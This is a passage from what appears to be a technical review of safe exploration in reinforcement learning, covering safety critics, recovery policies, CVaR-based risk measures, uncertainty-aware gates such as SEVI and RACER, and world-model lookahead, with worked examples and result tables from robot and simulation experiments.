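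Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted chance of failure stays below the threshold throughout the second stage. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the practice data cover every state and action that the agent will meet later. An exploring agent is likely to break the second assumption. The proof also assumes that any step that can cause a failure does so with a probability above the threshold, so it does not cover rare accidents.

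Even an exact critic would promise less than its threshold suggests. SQRL's default settings were a discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. A fall that is certain to happen in six steps then has a value of 0.7⁶ = 0.118, and the gate blocks it. If the fall is seven steps away the value is 0.082, and it passes. Small risks that recur slip through as well. For a robot with a 1% chance of falling at every step, the critic's value is

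0.7 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.023,

far below the threshold. Over a run of 500 steps, the length used for the walking robot, its chance of falling is 99%. Anyone who reads a threshold of 0.1 as "at most one run in ten ends badly" has misread it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by constraining the chance that the system stays in its safe set for the whole run.

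Raising the discount factor towards 1 brings the value closer to the true chance of failure, but it makes the critic harder to use. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues mapped their critics' values for several navigation tasks in *Recovery RL* (2020). A higher factor usefully made the warning begin further from the obstacles, but when the factor was too high, the warning covered so much of the map that safe and unsafe places were hard to tell apart.

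### Handing control to a recovery policy

Sampling another action from the policy helps only if the policy can produce a safe one. A robot that has started to topple may need a movement that its walking policy never generates. Recovery RL therefore trains two policies: a task policy, trained to maximize reward without regard to safety, and a recovery policy, trained only to lower the critic's value. The recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's value for the task policy's action exceeds the threshold.

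The critic and the recovery policy both learn from recorded violations before the task begins, and continue to learn during it. For the navigation tasks, the researchers produced these violations by placing the agent at random and steering it into the nearest obstacle. The collisions are real, but the researchers can control their timing and force.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to both to avoid dividing by zero. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. They then tested it on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms that move somewhat imprecisely. Using only images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored about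 three times higher than the better of two alternatives, an agent with no constraint and a penalty method that used the same critic.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from three training runs per method. The score also excludes the data collected to train the critic, which for this task was 6,000 recorded steps, including 649 violations. That many violations is acceptable when each is light contact with plastic, but would not be if each one wrecked a robot arm.

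Handing over control can keep the task policy from learning about the actions it proposes. Suppose the task policy proposes a lunge, the recovery policy steps back instead, and the agent logs the step back as its action. The task policy learns nothing about lunging and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL instead records the lunge as the action, together with what actually happened next, so the task policy learns that proposing a lunge does not advance the task. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the simulated test task, which was to pull one block out from among others.

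Relabelling suits the algorithm in Recovery RL, but not algorithms such as PPO, whose updates assume that the policy in training chose every recorded action. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adjusting the main policy only on the steps it chose, while still counting the rewards earned under recovery towards the result of the run. Its gate uses a region around the robot's normal standing posture instead of a critic, and a ready-made recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves that region. On three simulated robots, this gave 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls in training than plain PPO, with rewards at least as high. Much of that reduction depends on having a good recovery controller before training starts.

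### When the recovery policy fails

A violation under Recovery RL can happen either because the critic did not predict it or because the recovery policy took over but could not prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often the recovery policy was in control when a violation occurred. They tested two versions, one that learns its recovery actions directly and one that plans them with a learned model of how the system moves.

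| Task | Recovery learned directly | Recovery planned with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot, seen through a camera | 0% | not run |

In the maze and the plain block task, the critic gave a warning before nearly every violation, but the recovery policy failed to prevent it. Some of these warnings probably came too late for any recovery to work, yet those violations still count as recovery failures. On the surgical robot, every violation happened without a warning, so better recovery would not have helped. The simulated tasks were therefore a poor guide to what would go wrong on the physical robot.

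Recovery is also harder for some robots than for others. Daneshmand and colleagues found that Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, fell in 8.7% of its recoveries, over 40 times the rate for HalfCheetah, a simpler simulated runner.

A backup controller can become inadequate as the main policy improves. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated racing car with a fixed backup controller that braked hard and steered towards the middle of the track. At first, the car completed nearly 80% of a lap, compared with little more than 5% without the backup. Then it learned to drive faster while staying just short of the point where the backup would take over. At the higher speed, full braking made the car lose its grip and spin, so it completed less of the lap as training went on. A backup controller that kept learning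 alongside the driving policy recovered more smoothly.

Learning a recovery policy by trial and error is itself risky, because the policy has to practise close to failure. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, avoid this by training the recovery policy beforehand on recordings of a person steering the robot out of danger. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes keeping several backup policies, so that safety does not depend on one. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where the critic works but recovery does not. This would not have helped their surgical robot, because its critic gave no warning when one was needed.

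### Who acts after the action

The equation for the safety critic contains the next action, a′, so the risk of an action depends on which policy chooses the next one. In the example of the cup at the edge of the table, the push has a value of 0.405 if the next action comes from a policy that knocks the cup off half the time. If it comes from a recovery policy that fails one time in ten, the value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, which is low enough for the same push to pass either threshold.

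A critic trained on old data can misjudge the current agent's risk of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that data from early training, when the policy acted almost at random, made careful actions look dangerous because reckless ones usually followed. They trained the critic on new runs in which it was already screening the policy's actions. This worked poorly at first because the new critic predicted that most actions would fail and rejected nearly all of them, including the safe actions that would have corrected its estimates. In practice, the researchers compromised by collecting data with the screened policy but calculating each training target as if the next action would come from the unscreened policy.

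Another approach is to estimate whether a dedicated backup policy could still rescue the system after the action. Hans and colleagues defined their safety function this way in 2008, and Chen and colleagues do something similar for the racing car. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) first train a robot arm to evade obstacles from any starting position, then use that backup policy to estimate the collision risk of actions in other tasks. Because the estimate doesn't depend on the task policy, the backup policy can be trained once and used for many tasks. This approach is also more permissive, since it allows any action after which rescue is possible. However, the estimate holds only if the backup policy takes over in time and performs as well as it did in training.

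### Learning from few failures

A critic can learn which earlier actions are risky only from violations in its training data, and a careful robot produces few. In the data recorded in advance for the block task, 363 of 20,000 steps (1.8%) were violations. Recovery RL still did well when the researchers cut the data to 1,000 steps, which at the same rate would contain about 18 violations, but it got significantly worse with fewer steps. Removing the recorded data hurt performance much more than stopping the critic and recovery policy from learning during the task, so most of their skill evidently came from the recorded failures.

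When such data isn't available, the critic can be trained to overestimate risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a training term that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the records. The two effects largely cancel when the policy keeps to familiar actions, but only the increase applies to new ones, so their estimated risk is higher than the data alone would support. The agent redraws an action up to 100 times to find one with a low enough estimated risk, and if none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

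Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained a critic to predict whether an action would lead to failure. In simulated tasks that included pushing a block and walking on four legs, this cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The agent needed no prior data, only a signal that a failure had occurred. The researchers acknowledge that the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can predict failures.

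Fewer failures do not prove that the critic is accurate. Chen and colleagues tested accuracy on two textbook control problems whose safe states can be calculated exactly. They trained critics using different rules on the same randomly generated actions, then measured how reliably each critic ranked unsafe states above safe ones. SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the easier problem, keeping a particle within bounds, and less well on steering a simple car. The conservative rule did consistently worse than SQRL's. A third rule, which trains the critic on the distance to the nearest boundary, was almost perfect on both problems.

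The comparison favours the distance rule, because a distance carries far more information than a yes-or-no label. When a car passes ten centimetres from a wall, the measurement provides training data about collisions without the car having one. Where sensors can measure how close the robot came to failing, using that distance seems a better way to deal with the shortage of failures than adding pessimism. But many violations have no such measure. For instance, it isn't obvious what distance to record when a robot hand nearly drops a cube.

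A critic trained on too little data can also make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar states, so Shithil and Liu's critic estimates its uncertainty as well as the risk.

### Thresholds that stop learning

The simplest protection against a poor critic is a strict threshold, but the agent then learns more slowly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found this in every comparison they plotted, with lower limits bringing fewer failures and slower progress on the task. Their threshold adjusts itself after each round of training:

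threshold = (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − failure rate in the last round).

With γ = 0.99, an allowed rate of 3% and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003. If 5% of the last round's runs failed, the threshold becomes negative, so no action can pass, and the agent takes the least risky action it can find until the failure rate comes down. Even with the allowed rate set to zero, there were still quite a few failures early in training, when the critic was too inaccurate for any threshold to help.

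A weak recovery policy also limits exploration if the risk estimate depends on it. Hans and colleagues ran their turbine with two backup policies, a simple hand-written rule and a policy learned from a teacher's record of only 324 steps. The learned policy was worse at bringing the turbine back, so the safety function rejected actions sooner than necessary and the agent explored a smaller area.

Excess caution is hard to correct from experience, as it was for the simulated traders that gave up large orders after a few unlucky losses. SQRL counters it during practice by choosing actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, so that it collects data where they are most useful to the critic. This is sensible in a simulator but much less so on an expensive robot, because these actions are the most likely to do damage if the risk estimate is slightly too low. SafeExplorer proceeds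 more slowly, starting with a small permitted region around the standing posture and widening it on a schedule, so the robot has had some practice before it reaches positions from which it could fall.

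## Rare bad outcomes and doubtful predictions

A safety critic reduces an action's possible outcomes to a single average, which can hide a rare disaster and doesn't show how much data the average is based on.

Suppose an action has ten equally likely outcomes, nine worth +1 and one worth −8. Its average is 0.1, the same as for an action that always yields 0.1. But the worst fifth of its outcomes, the −8 and one of the +1s, average −3.5, which is the action's conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 20%.

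### Averaging over the worst cases

CVaR equals the ordinary average when the chosen fraction is 100%, and it approaches the worst possible outcome as the fraction shrinks. For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest ones. Value at risk, an older measure, gives only the boundary where the worst fraction begins. In the example, the boundary of the worst fifth is +1. If the −8 became −800, that boundary would stay the same, but CVaR would drop from −3.5 to −399.5.

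Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used CVaR to test how well limits on expected cost control the worst runs. They took policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, each with a cost limit of 25 per run. For each policy, they averaged the ten costliest of 100 runs, and the results were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average. Those trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) met it, with a mean cost of 19, but their costliest tenth of runs averaged 139.

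### Critics that learn a whole distribution

A distributional critic estimates the probability distribution of returns for each state and action, whereas an ordinary critic estimates only the expected return. Some distributional critics divide the possible returns into bins and give each bin a probability. Others output quantiles, such as the return that 90% of runs exceed.

Training works backwards from later steps to earlier ones, as it does for a safety critic, but with distributions in place of single numbers:

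Z(s, a) ← r + γZ(s′, a′).

Suppose the critic predicts that the next state leads to a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. If the current step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the training target for the current action is 10 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The distribution shows the 10% chance of a return of 1, which is hard to infer from the mean of 9.1.

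Critics that output quantiles learn them through a penalty that weighs underestimates and overestimates differently. For the cost that 90% of runs stay below, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the output falls below an observed cost and 0.1 for each unit it rises above one. Training therefore moves the output toward the value that only a tenth of observed costs exceed. The algorithm then averages the worst quantiles to get CVaR.

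It takes less computation to learn only a mean and a variance and assume that costs follow a bell curve. The original version of Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an influential method from 2021, did this. The assumption fails for rare accidents. If nine runs in ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. A bell curve with those values has a CVaR of about 63 at 10%, but the true figure is 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same kind of underestimate in its experiments.

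That paper also objects to estimating CVaR from samples, because the estimate depends on a small share of the runs. With 50 runs, the worst 10% is five runs, so one unlucky crash can change the estimate a great deal. According to *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), training on the worst cases also gives less weight to the runs that went well, so the robot may need more practice to learn the task.

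### RACER: a car that raises its own speed limit

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applied CVaR to a small off-road car that learned to drive fast by practising outdoors. It uses an actor-critic method, in which a policy (the actor) learns to choose the actions that a critic scores highest. Here the score is the CVaR of the return, so an action that usually goes well but occasionally rolls the car over gets a low score.

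RACER trains several distributional critics on the same data, from different random starting points, and pools their predictions. Suppose four of five critics predict a return of 10 with certainty, and the fifth predicts an even chance of 10 or 0. Taken separately, their CVaRs at 10% are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, which average 8. In the pooled distribution, a return of 0 has a probability of 10%, so the pooled CVaR is 0, although the mean is 9.

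Stachowicz and Levine prove that the CVaR of the critics' pooled predictions can never exceed the average of their separate CVaRs. Disagreement between critics therefore tends to lower an action's score, and critics disagree most where they have little data. In one simulated rollover, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the danger. The mean prediction stayed high, but the CVaR fell sharply.

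The car's speed limit starts low, and the algorithm raises it only while doing so improves the same score, the predicted CVaR. The critics could still wrongly predict that untried speeds are safe, so training also spreads out their predictions for actions beyond the limit.

On a figure-of-eight course, the tenth-scale car failed twice during training with RACER and four times with an earlier system that had no risk estimate. None of RACER's failures happened above 2 metres a second, but two of the earlier system's did. RACER also reached a higher final speed, 3.32 metres a second against 2.92. Failure counts this small could differ by chance, so the simulated results are stronger evidence. They are averages over five training runs, with speeds in metres a second.

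| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Speed, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Speed, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk estimate | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without the uncertainty estimate | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the adjustable limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

The comparison puts the safety critic at a disadvantage because it had no earlier practice stage in which to learn from failures. Still, RACER had far fewer rollovers than any other method that Stachowicz and Levine tried in the driving tests, and this did not reduce its speed. They suggest that crashes are outliers that distort an ordinary critic's estimates, so a car that crashes less also learns better. Scoring actions by the worst 10% of returns made the car faster than scoring them by the average, but the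 more cautious settings of 5% or less made it much slower.

RACER needs some actions that are fairly safe from the start. Driving slowly meets that need, but a robot can't learn to jump a gap by starting slowly. Stachowicz and Levine say the method reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them, and that a full-size autonomous car would need more than it provides.

### When the tail will not come down

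A good estimate of the tail does not ensure that an agent can do anything about it. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint on navigation among dense hazards:

- a gate that predicts whether a violation is still avoidable;
- a policy that can see how much of its cost budget remains;
- a penalty that responds to the costliest recent runs;
- a distributional critic that penalises CVaR.

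As each constraint tightened, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost in the worst tenth of runs was still above about 130, more than five times the limit.

The results differed for simulated running robots with a speed limit. On the two tasks where the worst runs had been highest in cost, a CVaR critic and an ordinary penalty method aimed at lowering average cost both brought those runs within the limit without reducing the return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference arises because a runner can often obey the speed limit and still run well, whereas safe navigation runs were either rare or earned low returns. Their experiments do not isolate the cause. If they are right, a designer should check whether runs that are both safe and successful occur at all before developing a more elaborate critic.

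Part of the gap may arise because the critic estimates the CVaR of discounted costs from the current state onwards, while the cost of a whole run is undiscounted and includes what the agent has already incurred. Keeping this estimate low at every step therefore does not cap the average cost of the worst runs.

CVaR also throws away everything outside the chosen fraction. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, used a measure called entropic risk, which counts every outcome but gives bad ones much more weight:

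risk-adjusted return = (1/k) × ln E[exp(k × return)].

A negative k makes the agent cautious. For the action with nine outcomes of +1 and one of −8, k = −0.1 gives −0.36 and k = −1 gives −5.7, compared with the average of 0.1. The drawback is that the calculation can produce numbers too large for a computer's usual number format. With k = −1, for example, a return of −1,000 requires the exponential of 1,000. Granados and Pacheco therefore keep the critic's output as a logarithm and rescale its updates.

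The tests of the method used three simulated walking and swimming robots, with added zones where the reward was random. The robots mostly kept out of these zones and earned returns comparable to those of earlier cautious methods. But the added noise averaged zero and caused no damage, so the tests measured how well the robots avoided noise and gave little evidence about preventing accidents. The designer also has to tune k for each task.

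### Estimating what the agent does not know

Every tail estimate depends on what the critic has learned. If no run in the data ended in a rollover, a single distributional critic may assign rollovers zero probability. Such a critic doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, but there are several ways to estimate it.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data. Their outputs become similar where data are plentiful and are likely to differ elsewhere, so the spread of the outputs is used as a measure of ignorance. Training and running several networks takes more computation than using one. The networks can also all make the same mistake, for instance if an important object is missing from every camera image. *BCPPO* (2026), which penalises disagreement between critics during training, cautions that the size of the disagreement is not the probability that a situation is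 unfamiliar and gives no strict guarantee about the tail.

Dropout requires training only one network. The program runs it several times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its internal units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Each decision still takes several passes through the network.

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) trains one network to output, in a single pass, a prediction and numbers that describe how noisy the data are and how much evidence supports the prediction.

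Adding an uncertainty estimate can make a tail estimate less accurate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) reports that a noisy training method for tracking uncertainty destabilised the quantiles when applied to the cost critic. The CVaR estimates became inaccurate and the agent violated its constraints.

### SEVI: stopping for risk or for lack of evidence

Shithil and Liu built evidential regression into the safety critic of SEVI, their system for robots that learn on real hardware. For each proposed action, the critic outputs four numbers:

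- m, the estimated risk on a log-odds scale;
- ν, the strength of the evidence for m, which works like a count of imaginary observations;
- α and β, which together describe how noisy the training targets are.

A standard function turns m into a risk between 0 and 1:

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

An m of 0 means a risk of 0.5, and an m of −2 means 0.12. The other three outputs give the epistemic variance, which is the critic's uncertainty about m:

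variance = β / (ν(α − 1)).

Two actions can have the same m = −2, α = 2 and β = 0.5 but different values of ν. The variance is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for the action with ν = 0.1 and 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 for the action with ν = 10. Both have an estimated risk of 0.12, so a gate that checked only the risk would pass both.

SEVI's gate switches control to the recovery policy if either the risk or the variance exceeds its threshold. For plugging in a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for variance, so the gate blocks the action with little evidence and allows the other.

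Training uses the same kind of target as an ordinary safety critic, converted to log-odds. An extra penalty discourages confident mistakes:

penalty = |target − m| × (2ν + α).

If m is off by 1 and α is 2, the penalty is 22 when ν is 10 and only 2.2 when ν is 0.1. The penalty therefore trains the critic to output weak evidence where its predictions are often wrong.

### SEVI on a real robot

In the hardware experiment, a Franka arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a motherboard. Shithil and Liu gave each method three separate three-hour training sessions and tested each final policy on 50 attempts. The table shows averages over the three sessions.

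| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56 | 0.71 |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery | 35 | 0.68 |
| SEVI, checking risk only | 32 | 0.66 |
| SEVI, checking risk and variance | 15 | 0.83 |

All the filtered methods used the same recovery policy, so the difference came from the critic and the gate, and nearly all of it came from the variance check. Without that check, SEVI did about as well as the SQRL-style critic, and both succeeded slightly less often than the robot with no filter.

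Even so, 15 unsafe events in three hours is one every 12 minutes. That rate may be acceptable for a connector that jams, but not for an arm working next to a person. The gains were also smaller on a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, where SEVI had 310 unsafe events during training, 13% fewer than the SQRL-style critic's 358.

Shithil and Liu also compared how well each critic detected unsafe runs on the USB task. They repeated the test after adding unrelated objects and rearranging the cables, so that the new situations differed from those in training (a distribution shift).

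| Critic | Unsafe runs detected, familiar scene | Unsafe runs detected, changed scene | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL-style | 58% | 51% | 2.4 ms |
| Dropout | 67% | 40% | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble | 82% | 43% | 8.2 ms |
| SEVI | 82% | 57% | 2.6 ms |

SEVI still did best in the changed scene, but it missed 43% of the unsafe runs. As its detection of unsafe runs fell, its false alarms on safe runs also fell, from 14% to 9%. A gate that reacts to unfamiliarity should raise more alarms when the scene changes, including false ones, so the variance evidently did not respond strongly enough to the kind of change it was meant to detect.

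SEVI's speed made little difference here because the robot made only ten decisions a second, and even the ensemble finished well within the 100 milliseconds available for each. A single pass would matter more with larger networks or faster control.

Shithil and Liu state that SEVI cannot formally guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learned from limited data.

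### Can a fixed threshold work?

A variance threshold of 0.45 does not correspond to a fixed amount of ignorance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) showed that fitting the network to data does not determine ν. The quality of the fit depends only on m, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/(να), so a change in β can cancel a change in ν.

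For example, in SEVI's formulas with α = 2, the pairs ν = 10, β = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, β = 0.05 both give a combination of 0.275, so they fit the data equally well. But the epistemic variance is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. With a threshold of 0.45, the gate would pass the action in the first case and block it in the second.

The extra penalty during training has to determine ν, and it does so indirectly. Meinert and colleagues found that ν ends up lowest where the network was slow to fit the data, especially early in training. Data is often scarce where fitting is slow, which is why the method tends to work. In a test on 1,000 artificial data points, the network correctly gave high epistemic uncertainty outside the range it had trained on, but its estimate of the noise peaked at around 0.7 when the true value was 3 everywhere. Meinert and colleagues concluded that only relative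 changes in the epistemic value are meaningful. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of evidential methods in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024).

SEVI can still work without a true variance. Shithil and Liu chose its thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, so the gate needs only a useful ranking of actions. Changing both thresholds by 20% altered success on the USB task by less than 5%. When they trained the critic on more runs from one failure-prone region, its variance there fell, as it should. But a threshold set for one trained network may not suit another, and a different robot or task needs its own. Checking whether the risk figures match how often failures happen requires separate calibration tests.

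### Should novelty count as danger?

SEVI and RACER both make the agent more cautious where data are scarce, whereas novelty bonuses reward it for going there. Researchers disagree about which approach is right.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the theoretical case for caution. They start from an earlier proof that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy in any possible environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. If the environment could contain anything, even a very intelligent agent cannot know in advance which untried actions are traps. They argue that guidance must come from trusted mentors outside the agent, who can be people or other programs.

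Their agent earns rewards between 0 and 1, but its designers build in the belief that a loss as large as −L is possible. Say L is 100 and the agent is earning 0.9 a step. A new plan might raise that to 1, but if the agent gives it a 1% chance of leading to −100, the plan's expected value is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

so the agent keeps to what it knows. When the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that certain simply describable events never happen for the first time under the agent's own control.

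The agent needs a great deal of supervision. In the schedule used for the proof, a mentor takes over at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and stays for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, a mentor has a 1% chance of taking over at step one million and would stay for about 230 steps, so mentors would still be choosing about 70% of the actions. Their share would fall to about 4% only after a trillion steps. No computer could run this idealised agent exactly, so the result holds in principle but does not provide a practical robot design.

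Agents can also be too cautious to learn. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained WCSAC, a risk-averse agent, on a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route had a lower average cost but a small chance of a cost far above the limit. The long route had a fixed cost within the limit, so a cautious agent should have taken it. WCSAC took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long route's cost and exploring too little to correct the estimate.

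Their remedy, ORAC, trains several cost critics and explores as if the lower end of their estimates were correct:

optimistic cost = average estimate − k × spread of the estimates.

With an average of 30, a spread of 8 and k = 1, the optimistic cost is 22, which is below a limit of 25, so the agent has reason to try the action. A pessimistic gate would add the spread, get 38 and block the action. ORAC learned the long route. ORAC uses the optimistic cost only to gather data, while the policy it is training uses the critics' average.

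RACER lowers an action's score when its critics disagree and ORAC raises it, yet experiments support both methods. The difference lies in the consequences of a mistake. RACER controlled a car that could roll over, whereas ORAC was tested only in simulations, where entering a penalized square does no damage. Optimism suits settings where the agent can recover from a bad trial and learn from it, while Ebtekar and Cohen's argument applies where it cannot.

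Designers can also combine pessimism and optimism. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses pessimism to keep the agent within its constraints and optimism to direct exploration. The agent failed to expand the region it could safely use when it had too little optimism, and it spent its time exploring and earned less reward when it had too much. More pessimism made violations less likely but lowered performance.

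Some unfamiliar situations aren't worth exploring even when they are harmless. For example, a screen of random noise stays unpredictable however long an agent watches it. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites research suggesting that people's curiosity depends more on how quickly their uncertainty shrinks than on how large it is. A robot that followed this rule would stop watching the screen, but it could still explore something dangerous if it could learn about it quickly.

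Avoiding unfamiliar actions can prevent a robot from learning a task, although in SEVI the robot that avoided them learned the task best. Its task policy began with 50 successful demonstrations, so the familiar actions already included a way to insert the plug. If the demonstrations had not contained a solution, the same gate could have kept the robot from ever finding one, because blocking an unfamiliar action keeps it unfamiliar.

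### Loosening the gate with experience

A compromise is to begin cautiously and relax as the agent learns. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adjusts its gate's threshold using the recent errors of the agent's world model, which predicts what follows from each action. The paper calls this prediction error "curiosity". Large errors lower the threshold, so the gate intervenes sooner, and small errors raise it.

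The car can measure the error only after it acts, so its first action in an unfamiliar situation is still checked against the old threshold. Noise is also a problem, because unpredictable traffic on a familiar road may keep producing errors, and the gate would then stay strict however much the agent had learned.

*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets the algorithm's level of caution from the disagreement in an ensemble. It was tested on a simulated drone flying to a target among obstacles. In the most crowded setting, the drone reached the target on 64% of flights, against 52% for a drone that ignored risk, but it also collided more often, on 28% of flights against 25%. Adapting the caution cut the share of flights that ended with neither outcome from 23% to 8%, but it did not make the drone safer. The algorithm also tended to take more risk at first and less later, whereas a real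 drone needs more caution early on, before it has learned to fly.

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, tie the gate to the number of visits. Their agent counts where each action has led and uses the counts to estimate both the risk over the next few steps and the variance of that estimate. An action passes if this figure is below the limit:

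estimated risk + √(variance × C / (1 − C)).

C is the confidence that the agent requires, and it falls as visits to the state accumulate. With an estimated risk of 5% and a standard deviation of 2%, the figure that the agent compares with its limit is 11% at C = 0.9 and 7% at C = 0.5. An action that fails a 10% limit on the first visit can therefore pass later even if the estimates don't change. The estimated risk itself must still be below the limit.

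The tests used a slippery bridge in a simulated grid, where 4% of moves did not go as intended. An agent with no prior information and a risk limit of 33% fell 54 times in 500 attempts, or 11% of the time. With a stricter limit of 1%, it fell 418 times in 1,500 attempts, or 28% of the time, more than double the rate under the looser limit.

Mitta and colleagues traced this to the agent's first choice near a danger. When the agent first came within sight of one, it had no data and estimated that every action was riskier than 1%, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action now looked safest, and the agent chose it on every later visit. In one square the action was to stay put, so the agent stayed there until it happened to slip.

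A little prior knowledge removed the trap. Mitta and colleagues gave the agent a rough hint, as if it had already seen each move go the right way 12 times and each wrong way once. With the same 1% limit, the agent fell on average 0.5 times in 500 attempts and crossed the bridge 385 times. But when they added diagonal moves without changing the hint or the limit, it crossed only about 18 times in 500. Raising the limit to 33% increased the crossings to 445, with 39 falls.

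## Checking an action against a model of the world

An agent with a model of the world can simulate an unfamiliar action to predict its outcome before taking it, but the prediction is only as accurate as the model.

### Exploring only in a simulator

The most common approach in robotics is to do all the exploration in a physics simulator and then copy the finished policy to the robot. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes simulation as the cheapest source of experience for robots.

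The remaining risk comes from the simulator's errors. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists simplified contact, friction and deformation, missing delays and noise in motors and sensors, and differences in lighting and texture. The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which programmers vary the simulator's properties from run to run so that the policy has to cope with a range of them.

Suppose they vary the friction of the floor between 0.4 and 0.8, and the robot drives at 2 metres a second. Its stopping distance is

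speed² / (2 × friction × 9.8),

which is 0.51 metres at the slippery end of the range. A policy that brakes 0.6 metres from a wall never hits it in the simulator. On a wet floor with a friction of 0.2, the robot needs 1.02 metres, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 metres a second. No simulated run would have given a warning.

*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that randomization covers only the properties that somebody chose to vary. Randomizing over a wider range is not always enough either. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* cites a 2018 project with a four-legged robot in which varying the physics did not work well enough on its own. The researchers first had to model the motors better, and then randomized only what they were still unsure of.

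The method works on demanding tasks. *AGILE* (2026) reports that policies for five humanoid tasks, including standing up and dancing, all carried over to real robots. Failures during development came mainly from errors in modelling motors and contact, and from policies that moved more violently than real motors could. But the hardware tests were demonstrations without measured failure rates, so they show little about how often such a robot would fall.

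### FARL: looking a few steps ahead

A policy trained in a simulator or from human demonstrations usually needs more practice on the real robot, which means exploring again. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces FARL, a method designed to prevent failures at this stage. FARL starts with a task policy learned from demonstrations. It also uses a world model and a recovery policy, both trained beforehand and then kept fixed.

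Before each action, FARL does the following:

1. An encoder compresses the current state into a list of numbers, called the latent state.
2. The task policy proposes an action. The world model predicts whether it will cause a failure, and which latent state will follow.
3. The task policy proposes an action for that predicted state, and the process repeats for a fixed number of steps.
4. The program adds up the predicted failures, with later ones counting for less.
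5. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The sum is

c₀ + γ_risk × c₁ + γ_risk² × c₂ + …,

where c₀ is the predicted failure at the first step, c₁ at the second, and so on. With γ_risk = 0.9 and predictions of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, it comes to 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.324 = 0.434. A threshold of 0.3 would block the first action, although that action is almost harmless in itself. A failure beyond the last predicted step adds nothing to the sum.

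Unlike a safety critic trained on earlier versions of the task policy, FARL simulates the current policy, so only the model's predictions can be out of date.

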